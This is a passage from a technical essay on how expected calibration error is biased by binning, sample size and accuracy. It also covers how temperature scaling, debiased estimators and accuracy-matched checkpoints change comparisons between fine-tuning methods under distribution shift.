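A less accurate model therefore usually has a higher floor. With 5,000 examples, a perfectly calibrated model at p = 0.95 would appear better calibrated than an equally perfect one at p = 0.8, by 0.8 points. The floor also depends on refinement. If a calibrated model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, √(p(1−p)) is 0.46. If it has a 90% chance on half the questions and 50% on the rest, its accuracy is the same, but the average of √(p(1−p)) falls to 0.40 and the floor is lower.

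These floors are large compared with some reported results. LoRA's ECE on MNLI, measured with ten bins, was 1.7 points. On a test set of 10,000 examples in ten equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model with p = 0.8 would have an ECE of about 1.0 points.

Noise inflates the measured calibration error of well-calibrated models more than that of poorly calibrated ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of a bin's measured gap. If the true gap is σ, the expected measured gap is 0.17σ larger, and if the true gap is 2σ, it is only 0.02σ larger. With n = 333 and p = 0.8, σ is 2.2 points, so noise adds 1.7 points to a calibrated bin but only 0.04 to a bin that is off by 4.4 points. If full fine-tuning were off by 4.4 points in every bin and a robust method were perfectly calibrated, the measured lead would be about 2.7 points instead of 4.4, so noise can hide part of a real advantage as well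 as create a false one.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image networks and drew artificial test sets from the fits, so they knew the true calibration error. The upward bias of the binned estimate grew as the true error shrank. Detecting a true error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. They used the version of ECE that squares each gap and takes the square root of the weighted average, so their thresholds do not carry over exactly to ordinary ECE.

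### How the number of bins can reverse a comparison

Minderer and colleagues describe two biases in estimates of calibration error. Binning lowers the estimate because positive and negative gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel within a bin, while finite samples raise it. The upward bias depends on accuracy, and they derive it for squared ECE, the weighted average of the squared gaps across bins.

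Let ᾱ and c̄ be a bin's observed accuracy and mean confidence, and α and γ their expected values. For any random quantity, the expected square is the square of the mean plus the variance. The variance of an average of n_i terms is the variance of one term divided by n_i, so

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar c-\bar\alpha)^2\bigr] = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{1}{n_i}\,\mathrm{Var}(C-A)$$

where C is the confidence of one prediction and A is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Squared ECE weights the bin by n_i/N, with N the size of the test set, and the n_i cancels. Expanding the variance gives the total bias:

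$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Bigl[\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)(1-2\delta_i) + \mathrm{Var}(C \mid \text{bin } i)\Bigr]$$

Here δ_i is the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers within the bin. (The lemma as printed has 1 − δ_i, but its proof gives 1 − 2δ_i.) With reasonably narrow bins, δ_i is small, so once accuracy in a bin exceeds 50%, the bias falls as accuracy rises. Each extra bin adds a term to the sum, so the total bias grows with the number of bins.

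Two hypothetical models, each tested on 40,000 images, show how this can reverse a ranking. Model P has a true calibration error of 1.5 points, and Q, which is more accurate, has 2.0. The average variance term per bin is 0.14 for P and 0.08 for Q. The table shows the square root of the expected squared ECE, in points, assuming calibration gaps don't cancel within a bin.

| Bins | P (less accurate) | Q (more accurate) | Apparently better calibrated |
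|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 1.5 | 2.0 | P |
| 15 | 1.7 | 2.1 | P |
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.4 | about equal |
| 200 | 3.0 | 2.8 | Q |

Minderer and colleagues took a family of image networks that differed in size and pretraining, fine-tuned them all on ImageNet and applied temperature scaling. ECE was then almost a linear function of classification error, but the number of bins determined whether the line sloped up or down. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same predictions that accuracy helps calibration or that it hurts.

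Test-set size also distorts comparisons between ID and OOD data. The paper uses 100 equal-mass bins for both test sets, which puts 400 predictions in each bin for its 40,000 ImageNet images but only 100 for the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2. At p = 0.8, the noise floors are 1.6 and 3.2 points respectively, so a perfectly calibrated model would appear twice as badly calibrated on the shifted data because there are fewer images.

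They advise looking at accuracy and ECE together. The set of models that no other model beats on both measures rarely changed with the choice of bins, even when the ranking by ECE did. This helps when choosing among many models, but it does not settle a comparison such as LoRA against full fine-tuning, where each is ahead on one measure.

### Do sparse bins penalise accurate models?

Wang and Aitchison (2022) make an opposing argument in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their method, ShiftMatch, adjusts a trained network's internal features at test time so that their statistics match those of the training data. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, ShiftMatch had the best accuracy, but a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, had the best ECE.

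Wang and Aitchison warn that ECEs are hard to compare when accuracies differ this much. They suggest one reason is that a more accurate model has more confidences near 0 or 1, which leaves fewer predictions in the intermediate bins. Those bins then have larger sampling errors, which they say leads to a higher ECE.

The first part is correct, since a bin's expected gap grows as 1/√n when it empties. But ECE also multiplies the gap by the bin's share of the predictions. For a calibrated bin with n_m of the N predictions, the expected contribution is

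$$\frac{n_m}{N}\times 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}} \;=\; \frac{0.8}{N}\sqrt{n_m\,p(1-p)}$$

A bin contributes less to calibration error as it empties. The next table compares two perfectly calibrated models on 5,000 examples with five equal-width bins. The first model is 75% accurate and spreads its predictions evenly across the bins, while the second is 92% accurate and makes most of its predictions in the top bin. Gaps and contributions are in percentage points.

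| Typical confidence in bin | Predictions, 75% model | Expected gap | Contribution to ECE | Predictions, 92% model | Expected gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 100 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 100 | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 200 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 600 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 4,000 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
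| Whole test set | 5,000 | – | 1.00 | 5,000 | – | 0.61 |

In the lowest bin, the accurate model's expected gap is three times as large, but its contribution to ECE is only a third as large. Its reliability diagram would look worse in the middle even though its noise floor is lower. Sparse bins would raise a measure that ignores bin size, such as the largest gap in any bin. In squared ECE, the n_i in the weight cancels the n_i in the variance, so thinning out a bin doesn't change the bias from that bin until it is empty.

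A more accurate model can still have a higher floor under equal-width bins if its predictions occupy more bins, because the sum of the square roots is then larger. Suppose a third calibrated model gives all 5,000 answers a confidence near 0.6, so that it is about 60% accurate. It occupies only one bin, and its floor is 0.55 points, lower than that of the 75% model. Equal-mass bins remove this effect. With five of them, the 60% model's floor is 1.2 points, above the 75% model's 1.0.

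### Correcting or smoothing the estimate

Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tested. They used squared gaps, which probably explains some of that advantage, because a nearly empty bin then adds as much bias as a full one with the same variance. For the 92% model in the table, ordinary ECE has a floor of 0.61 points with equal-width bins and 0.64 with equal-mass bins. The stronger reason to use equal-mass bins when comparing methods is that the floor then doesn't depend on how many bins each method's predictions occupy.

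A debiased estimator subtracts the expected noise. When the confidences in a bin of n predictions are nearly equal, the corrected squared gap is

$$(\text{acc}-\text{conf})^2 - \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{n-1}$$

The subtracted term is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the bin's accuracy. It is larger when accuracy is near 50%, so the correction removes the advantage that a more accurate model gets from noise. Kumar and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate then grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than linearly. A corrected gap can be negative by chance, and the result is on a squared scale, so it isn't directly comparable with published ECEs. Debiasing also doesn't remove the arithmetic effect of accuracy. For the invented methods A and B, a perfect estimator would still give ECEs of 12 and 6 points.

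Roelofs and colleagues propose a second correction, the sweep estimator, which starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They reason that a sensible model's accuracy should not fall as its confidence rises, so a fall signals noise. In tests on ten networks, the standard 15-bin estimate led to the same choice of recalibration method as their reference calculation for 3, and the sweep estimator did for 7. The sweep estimator was less biased than the debiased one on realistic models but more biased on perfectly calibrated models.

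The sweep estimator is harder to justify on OOD data. Its argument that accuracy rises with confidence relies on models trained by maximum likelihood, and the paper assumes that differences between the data splits are negligible. Under shift, a model may be most confident on a kind of input that it consistently gets wrong, and the estimator would then stop adding bins because of a real failure of the model. It may also choose different numbers of bins for two methods, which adds another difference to the comparison.

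Kernel-smoothed ECE avoids arbitrary bin edges by estimating accuracy at each confidence level from all predictions, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. The analyst must still choose the kernel's width, which sets how quickly the weight falls off, and a wide kernel hides overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out, just as a wide bin does. Roelofs and colleagues found that one published version had the least bias of the estimators they compared for perfectly calibrated models but far more than the others for realistic ones. Smoothing also does not adjust for accuracy, so the accuracy estimate at each confidence level is still noisier where accuracy is close to 50%.

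### Intervals on the difference, and several seeds

An ECE difference needs an error bar, which a paired bootstrap can provide when both methods share a test set. The bootstrap draws test examples at random with replacement, computes both methods' ECEs on the same sample, records the difference, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an interval.

Pairing reduces the noise in the ECE difference because both methods get many of the same images right. Suppose two methods each have about 78% accuracy on 10,000 images and are overconfident in every bin, so that a difference in accuracy changes ECE by the same amount. Ignoring the smaller variation in confidence, the standard error of the ECE difference would be 0.59 points if each method had its own test set, and 0.32 points if they shared one and exactly one of them was right on 10% of the images. The 0.2-point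 difference between CaRot and LP-FT on the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2, after in-domain recalibration, would then be less than one standard error.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. One cause is that resampling adds noise to already noisy data. In a calibrated bin, the average squared gap is σ² in the original sample and about 2σ² in the resampled ones, so the bootstrap values centre on a number that is too high. Their alternative builds an interval from a debiased estimate of squared ECE and allows for the estimate behaving differently in calibrated and miscalibrated models.

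A bootstrap interval also keeps any bias in the difference. With 5,000 examples, two perfectly calibrated methods at p = 0.8 and p = 0.95 have noise floors in calibration error 0.8 points apart, and an ordinary paired bootstrap would centre on a spurious difference like this one. Debiasing the estimate on each draw reduces this bias. Neither the ordinary nor the debiased bootstrap corrects for the effect of unequal accuracy on the true calibration gaps.

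Resampling the test set doesn't measure variation in training. Two runs of the same method can differ because of the head's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Wang and Aitchison averaged their ordinary training baseline over five random seeds because its ECE varied so much. The average accuracy was also lower than an earlier paper reported, which they attribute to that paper's use of a single seed. Running several seeds shows whether a method's lead is repeatable, and can reveal whether the runs with lower ECE are just the more accurate ones. Averaging does not lower the noise floor, though, because every run has the same upward bias on the same test set.

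### A comparison that ignores how often each confidence occurs

ECE also depends on how a model's predictions are distributed. If a model is badly calibrated at one confidence level and well calibrated at another, its ECE depends on how many test examples fall at each. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, propose the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE) to remove this dependence. It compares two mappings from each vector of predicted probabilities, one to the labels that actually occur with it and one to the labels it predicts. The method estimates the first mapping from a finite sample without bins, using a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two predictions are.

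In the simplest example from the CKCE paper, a model predicts class 1 with probability 0.3 for one group of inputs and 0.6 for another, while the true probability is 0.5 for both. ECE, summed over the two classes, ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 depending on the proportion of inputs in each group, while CKCE is always 0.1. An earlier kernel measure, the squared kernel calibration error defined in *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022), also changes with the proportions because it compares joint distributions of predictions and labels.

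Moskvichev and Sejdinovic ranked four CIFAR-10 models using random samples of 500 test images. CKCE reproduced the ranking from all 10,000 images in 700 of 1,000 trials, while the earlier kernel measure failed in nearly half. In a second experiment, they changed the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet images by up to 50% in either direction. CKCE always ranked a vision transformer above a convolutional network, while the earlier measure's ranking changed with the brightness.

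They treat this stability as a success because they expect the relation between predictions and labels to stay the same when brightness changes. That is a strong assumption for OOD evaluation. Under shift, answers with 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time, and a useful measure has to respond to that. CKCE can respond in principle, because such a change alters the first mapping, but the brightness test does not show how well it does so.

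CKCE stays the same if a method is more accurate only because it makes more high-confidence predictions, with predictions at each confidence level as reliable as before. It changes if accuracy rises while the probabilities stay fixed, as with the invented methods A and B, because the mapping from predictions to labels changes. Like ECE, CKCE can be zero for a useless model. On ImageNet, a model that gave all 1,000 classes equal probability had an accuracy of 0.1% and the best CKCE in the comparison.

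## Recalibrating every method on in-domain data

Better bins and smoother estimators reduce the noise in a measured calibration error, but they don't change a model's overall confidence. Two methods can differ in ECE mainly because training left one slightly more confident on everything. In-domain recalibration fits a separate temperature for each method before the comparison, so that this difference can't determine the result.

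### The procedure

1. Set aside labelled ID examples before fine-tuning, and use them for nothing else.
2. Fine-tune each method as usual, with several random seeds.
3. Run every fine-tuned model on the held-out examples, store its logits, and find the temperature T that minimises the average log loss.
4. Freeze T, divide the model's OOD logits by it, and compute ECE and the signed gap from the new probabilities.
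5. Report these figures beside those for the model as trained.

The third step is still the standard recipe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives it for encoder models such as RoBERTa, as a short program that learns a single temperature from validation logits. The guide adds that per-class or per-bin temperatures may help when overconfidence varies by class or region, but that they need more validation data and risk overfitting. A single temperature is the better control for comparing fine-tuning methods, because a more flexible correction could fit the held-out set more closely for one method than for another, adding a new difference to the comparison.

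It helps to know exactly what log loss equalises. For an example with true class y, the derivative of the loss with respect to 1/T is the average logit under the model's own probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. The fitted temperature makes these derivatives average to zero. In a task with two classes, let m be the gap between the larger and the smaller logit, c the confidence after scaling, and r equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condition then becomes

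$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,(c_i-r_i)=0$$

If every example has the same logit gap m, mean confidence equals accuracy. Otherwise, the equality holds for weighted averages that give confident predictions more weight. Suppose half the examples have a logit gap of 4 and 90% accuracy, and the other half have a gap of 1 and 70% accuracy. Minimizing log loss gives a temperature of about 1.7. Mean confidence is then 77.9% and accuracy is 80%, so the model is still 2.1 points underconfident in domain.

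*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes choosing the temperature that makes mean confidence on the validation set equal accuracy. In the two-group example, that temperature is about 1.5. But for a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, the paper found that this rule and minimizing log loss gave indistinguishable reliability diagrams. Log loss remains a sensible default if the analyst also reports the remaining ID signed gap.

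### What one temperature leaves alone

Temperature scaling corrects uniform overconfidence or underconfidence and cannot change accuracy. With two classes, it cannot change refinement either, because confidence rises with the logit gap at every temperature. The examples therefore keep their order from least to most confident, and AUROC stays the same.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can slightly change how predictions rank by confidence. Take one prediction with logits 2, 0 and 0, and another with logits 1.5, 0 and −5. Their confidences are 0.79 and 0.82 at T = 1, but 0.96 and 0.95 at T = 0.5. The order reverses because the first prediction has two weak competing classes, and a lower temperature reduces the probability of both.

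*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers, found that temperature scaling changed AUROC in practice. The models whose AUROC improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1. An improvement in AUROC did not imply one in ECE, or the reverse. AUROC is therefore worth reporting, and worth recomputing after scaling, because methods that correct the level of confidence can worsen its ranking of predictions. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most confidence-estimation methods, including popular calibration methods, made misclassified examples harder to detect.

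A single temperature also can't always fix calibration. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) cites several studies in which changes to training, such as data augmentation or a different loss, beat temperature scaling alone, and looks for conditions under which scaling provably fails. These limits make the control informative, because no method could keep a calibration advantage if scaling always produced perfect calibration.

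### The fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence

Write a for accuracy and q for mean confidence after recalibration, each measured on ID and on OOD data. Adding and subtracting the ID values splits the OOD signed gap into three parts:

$$q_{\text{OOD}}-a_{\text{OOD}} = (q_{\text{ID}}-a_{\text{ID}}) + (a_{\text{ID}}-a_{\text{OOD}}) - (q_{\text{ID}}-q_{\text{OOD}})$$

Recalibration brings the term in the first brackets close to zero. What remains is

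$$\text{OOD signed gap} = \text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in confidence}$$

After recalibration, a model's overconfidence on OOD data equals its drop in accuracy minus its drop in confidence. The absolute value of this difference is a lower bound on ECE.

The three invented methods show how this changes a comparison. Assume that the task has two classes and that each method gives every example in a domain the same confidence. All three methods get 90% of ID examples right. On those examples, A and B are 92% confident and C is 84% confident.

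For method A, a confidence of 92% corresponds to a logit gap of ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44 and 90% to a gap of 2.20, so the temperature is 2.44/2.20 = 1.11. A's OOD confidence of 82% corresponds to a gap of 1.52. Dividing by 1.11 gives 1.36, or a confidence of 79.6%. For C, the temperature is 1.66/2.20 = 0.75, so recalibration raises its confidence.

| Method | OOD accuracy | OOD confidence as trained | OOD gap as trained | Temperature | OOD confidence after | OOD gap after |
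|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 82 | 12 | 1.11 | 79.6 | 9.6 |
| B | 76 | 82 | 6 | 1.11 | 79.6 | 3.6 |
| C | 70 | 76 | 6 | 0.75 | 82.2 | 12.2 |

After recalibration, C has a larger OOD calibration gap than A, reversing their original order. As trained, C was 6 points underconfident in domain. Under shift it lost 20 points of accuracy and 8 points of confidence, so its OOD gap was −6 + 20 − 8 = 6. The initial underconfidence offset part of the overconfidence caused by the shift. Recalibration removes that underconfidence. C's confidence now falls by 7.8 points under shift and A's by 10.4, so their gaps are 20 − 7.8 = 12.2 and 20 − 10.4 = 9.6. A's confidence also fell more than C's before recalibration.

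This result does not depend on choosing 90% as the common starting level. With a temperature of 1.47, A has the same 84% ID confidence as C, and its OOD confidence falls to 73.7%. Its gap is then 3.7 points, against C's 6. A larger temperature can therefore make A more cautious while keeping it better calibrated than C on this OOD data.

B keeps its six-point lead over A. By the identity, the lead comes from accuracy, which falls by 14 points for B and 20 for A, while confidence falls by 10.4 points for both. Recalibration removed the difference in level but did not change the difference in accuracy.

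Real measurements suggest that the signed gap often makes up most of the OOD error. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) tested ResNet-50, an image network, on microscope images of cells from 14 experiments not used in training or calibration. After ordinary temperature scaling, mean confidence and accuracy differed by 13.7 points on average, and the average ECE was 13.8. On ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet test images, the figures were 4.0 and 5.7. The ImageNet-C test used 100 bins, so sampling noise probably accounts for some of the extra ECE.

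### Evidence that rankings change

Label smoothing is a real counterpart to method C. Minderer and colleagues trained models with different amounts of it on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, the models trained with label smoothing had the lowest ECE, but they still recommend training without it and fitting a temperature afterwards. They explain that, as in the example, an underconfident model may look better calibrated as the corruption gets worse, because its underconfidence offsets the usual drift towards overconfidence. They call this a confounder. After temperature scaling, calibration error rose with the severity of the shift for every model.

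*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss and with Brier score loss, and reports a clear reversal on in-domain data.

| Network | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE as trained | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | Cross-entropy | 95.5 | 2.15 | 0.93 |
| WideResNet | Brier | 95.8 | 0.92 | 1.88 |
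| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 93.1 | 3.75 | 1.41 |
| ResNet-50 | Brier | 94.6 | 2.03 | 1.67 |

The Brier-trained WideResNet led by 1.2 points before scaling and trailed by about 1 point after it. The reported spread on each scaled figure is about 0.2, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The order also switches for the ResNet-50, but the 0.26-point difference there is smaller than the spread of the cross-entropy figure (0.43) and about as large as that of the Brier figure (0.24). Scaling made the Brier-trained WideResNet worse even in domain. This can happen because temperature scaling uses the temperature that minimises log loss, which need not be the one that minimises ECE.

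Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found more generally that networks trained with regularisation are better calibrated, but that post-hoc methods such as temperature scaling then improve them less. A likely reason is the loss of refinement that Singh and colleagues found with label smoothing, because temperature scaling cannot restore it. Like their result, this one may not apply to methods that constrain weights rather than outputs.

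Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, thought this observation rested on too few cases, so they tested it on 6,466 small image networks with different wiring. They ranked the networks by ECE on CIFAR-10 before and after temperature scaling, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The correlation was nearly zero, so scaling changed the order of about half the pairs. They report similar results for CIFAR-100, a reduced version of ImageNet, and 11 vision transformers they fine-tuned from ImageNet weights.

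A correlation near zero has two possible explanations. Scaling might reveal a different ranking, or it might remove nearly all the real differences and leave noise. Tao and colleagues kept 20% of each test set for fitting temperatures, which leaves 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for measurement. On that many images, a perfectly calibrated model with a 93% chance of being right on each one would still show an ECE of about 0.9 points with 15 equal-mass bins. ECE after scaling doubled when they used 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500. Pure noise in equal-mass bins would grow by factors of 2.6 and 5.8 relative to 15 bins. After scaling, ECE with 500 bins also had almost no correlation with ECE with 100 bins, so noise probably explains much of the result. Either way, a method's lead before scaling was a poor guide to its lead afterward.

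The comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers gives some contrary evidence. Architectures ranked similarly before and after temperature scaling, except for one family of small, fast networks that moved to the top on ECE. The weak models improved most and closed much of the gap. These classifiers differ far more in quality than a handful of fine-tuning methods applied to one pretrained model, and large differences are more likely to remain after any control.

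Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, define a reversal as a case where one model is no better than another before a transformation, such as temperature scaling or averaging the weights from several points in training, but is better after it. On satellite photographs in 62 land-use classes, temperature scaling alone changed which of two learning-rate schedules had the lower log loss at the fiftieth epoch. Most of their other results combine scaling with weight averaging or ensembling. The results concern log loss and classification error, so they are indirect evidence about ECE.

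Their explanation also applies to fine-tuning. Once a network fits a training example, it can lower the training loss further by enlarging its output weights, which makes it overconfident. If some training labels are wrong, the confident mistakes raise the test loss even while test accuracy keeps improving. In their experiments, the best temperature rose steadily during training. A researcher who picks the stopping point by unscaled validation loss will therefore stop too early, losing accuracy to avoid overconfidence that temperature scaling would have fixed.

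Ranjan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the stopping point and other settings by performance after the transformation. When comparing fine-tuning methods, this means tuning each one on its temperature-scaled ID loss. Otherwise, the stopping point chosen for full fine-tuning may suit the unscaled model instead of the scaled one. They saw the same reversals when they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on chat transcripts. Between the first and second passes through the data, test loss got worse for the unmodified model but kept improving with weight averaging and scaling.

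### Missing labels and models used as released

In-domain recalibration needs labelled ID data that the model did not train on. For a dataset as large as SNLI, setting aside a few thousand examples barely reduces the training data, but with only a few hundred labels in total, the loss is significant. In the invented example, a temperature moves a model's ID confidence to the accuracy observed on the held-out set. With 500 held-out examples and a true accuracy of 90%, that observed accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 points, which becomes about 1.5 points of OOD confidence for method A. With 5,000 examples, the error in OOD confidence falls to about 0.5 points. Fitting every method's temperature on the same held-out examples makes part of this error common to all methods, as pairing does for test sets.

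People who download a finished model may have no ID labels, and many who do never fit a temperature. Raw ECE is the relevant number for them, which is a good reason to report it. Their needs are a weaker reason to prefer a method with lower raw ECE, because a developer can fit the temperature T once and build it into the released model. Dividing the output layer's weights and biases by T has the same effect as dividing the logits by T.

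### In-domain temperatures under shift

A more serious worry is that the temperature may be wrong for the OOD data. In *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that temperatures fitted on in-domain data calibrate models less well as the shift grows. Yu and colleagues summarise the study as showing, more broadly, that models are much less calibrated under distribution shift.

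Comparing an in-domain temperature with an oracle temperature shows how far the in-domain one falls short. In *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on three domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and tested it on a fourth. They repeated this for each choice of test domain. The table shows the average ECE.

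| Dataset | As trained | ID temperature | Multi-domain temperature | Consistency-guided temperature | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9.83 | 9.06 | 9.50 | 4.31 | 3.60 |
| VLCS | 16.93 | 14.00 | 13.08 | 12.90 | 8.69 |
| Office-Home | 10.47 | 9.79 | 10.30 | 4.75 | 3.05 |
| Digits-DG | 12.55 | 11.08 | 10.85 | 6.53 | 4.74 |

The temperature fitted on in-domain data reduced ECE by only 9% to 36% as much as the oracle temperature did. On Caltech, one of the VLCS test domains, it raised ECE from 2.3 to 5.4 points.

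*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) reports that ID temperatures did harm more often. The paper tests ResNets, ensembles of ResNets, and epinets, which are small networks attached to a trained one to improve its uncertainty estimates. Temperatures tuned on ImageNet hurt every model on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool a ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C they hurt the ResNets and epinets but helped ensembles of more than three networks. The ensembles' temperatures were below 1, which raised confidence, and the improvement suggests that the ensembles were underconfident even on corrupted images. On ImageNet-A, average confidence was 34% to 42% and the epinets' accuracy was below 10%, so raising confidence could only do harm.

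These results show that in-domain recalibration is an unreliable way to get calibrated OOD probabilities, but they don't undermine its use as a control when comparing methods. The control doesn't require the ID temperature to eliminate the OOD gap. The gap that remains is the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence, which is the response to shift that robust fine-tuning is meant to improve. Recalibration doubled method C's OOD calibration error, so someone deploying C on those data should not recalibrate it, but the doubling also showed that C's earlier advantage came from its starting level of confidence.

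An oracle temperature can also show why a gap remains after in-domain recalibration. In the invented example, each method's oracle temperature brings its ECE to zero because each method has only one confidence per domain. The entire gap therefore comes from ID temperatures that don't suit the OOD data. The oracle temperatures are 1.79 for A, 1.32 for B and 1.36 for C, which are 1.6, 1.2 and 1.8 times their ID temperatures. C's recalibrated confidence needs the largest further correction, although its oracle temperature is lower than A's.

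Fitting and testing on the same OOD examples makes oracle results look slightly better than they should, but an analyst can avoid this by fitting on one half of the data and testing on the other. Also, an oracle temperature fitted by log loss doesn't give the lowest possible ECE. On one domain of Digits-DG, the temperature that Choi and colleagues fitted without any labels from that domain had an ECE of 1.9 points, compared with 4.6 for the oracle.

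### Temperatures from several domains

Some methods fall between a single ID temperature and the oracle, using variety among the available data to estimate a better temperature. Multi-domain temperature scaling, from Yu and colleagues, assigns each input its own temperature. It fits a separate temperature on labelled data from each available domain, then fits a linear regression that predicts these temperatures from the network's internal features. This gives a temperature for any new input, even when its domain is unknown.

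On the microscope images, this cut the ResNet-50's average ECE on unseen experiments from 13.8 points with one temperature to 5.3. On unseen ImageNet-C corruptions the improvement was smaller, from 5.7 to 4.6. Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. The bound is small when the calibration method works on every known domain and the new domain resembles some mixture of the known ones.

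The multi-domain method used labelled data from shifted domains, which ordinary in-domain recalibration does not have. For ImageNet-C, Yu and colleagues fitted temperatures on labelled images at the mildest and most severe corruption levels and tested on the levels between, although the networks had trained on clean ImageNet. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, where all the calibration data came from the three training domains, the multi-domain method did slightly better than a single in-domain temperature on two datasets and slightly worse on the other two. With three domains, the regression had only three distinct temperatures to learn from.

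Choi and colleagues keep a single temperature but change how they fit it. They swap the style or content of images inside the network and add a penalty to the log loss when the swap changes the model's predictions, because they had observed that predictions which vary under such swaps tend to be overconfident. The temperature came close to the oracle on PACS and Office-Home using labels from the training domains alone. On the photograph domain of PACS, however, it raised ECE from 1.3 to 8.6 points, probably because a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs was already well calibrated there.

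When comparing fine-tuning methods, these techniques work best as an additional test. If a robust method still leads when full fine-tuning has a multi-domain or consistency-guided temperature, better post-processing can't easily replace its advantage. These techniques can't replace the single temperature, because a temperature that varies by input can reorder predictions even in a two-class task. It therefore changes refinement as well as the level of confidence, using features that differ from one method to the next. The data also have to contain several domains. A model fine-tuned on MNLI could treat the genres in its training data as domains, but one fine-tuned on SNLI has only photograph captions.

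## Comparing methods at equal accuracy

After in-domain recalibration, the hypothetical method B still led A by six points, entirely because B got more answers correct. To tell whether a method is better calibrated and not just more accurate, an analyst has to hold accuracy fixed. Matched checkpoints, calibration curves and regression do this by comparing models as they are. Reweighting and subsetting change how much each prediction counts, which creates other problems.

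### Matching checkpoints and training settings

The most direct approach is to find versions of each method with the same OOD accuracy. An analyst saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) at several points in training, or trains each method at several regularisation strengths, for example by varying λ in weight decay towards the pretrained weights. The analyst then uses half of the labelled OOD data to pick the version of each method closest to a common target accuracy, and the other half to measure ECE. The split matters because a checkpoint that reaches an unusually high target was probably a little lucky on the examples used to select it, and the same luck lowers its ECE on them. Like an oracle temperature, this procedure uses OOD labels, so it is suitable only for analysis.

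Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared private and non-private fine-tuning at similar accuracy in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*. They studied DP-SGD, which limits the influence of any single training example by capping the size of its gradient and adding noise. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI with DP-SGD had an in-domain accuracy of 82.8% and an ECE of 16.6 points, compared with 86.4% and 7.0 points without privacy. Lower accuracy could have explained some of the private model's worse calibration, so they stopped non-private training early, at an accuracy within 1% of the private model's. The gap in ECE persisted.

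That experiment matched in-domain accuracy. Their results for models with different regularisation also allow a comparison at nearly equal OOD accuracy on SciTail, an entailment test built from science questions.

| RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI | SciTail accuracy | SciTail ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 77.6 | 21.7 |
| Non-private, no added regularisation | 78.5 | 13.5 |
| Non-private, dropout 0.2 | 77.2 | 10.8 |
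| Non-private, 2 epochs | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Non-private, 4 epochs | 78.0 | 9.4 |
| Non-private, 6 epochs | 78.4 | 8.1 |

All five non-private models are within one point of the private model's accuracy, and all have an ECE at least 8 points lower. The accuracy difference can explain at most about one of those points, so the private model is worse calibrated as trained.

The table also shows the main weakness of checkpoint matching, which is that checkpoints with equal accuracy can have different ECEs. The non-private ECEs range from 6.6 to 13.5 points, so a robust method with an ECE of 10 could beat full fine-tuning or lose to it, depending on which matched checkpoint the analyst chose. A rule fixed in advance, such as taking the matched checkpoint with the lowest temperature-scaled ID loss, removes that choice.

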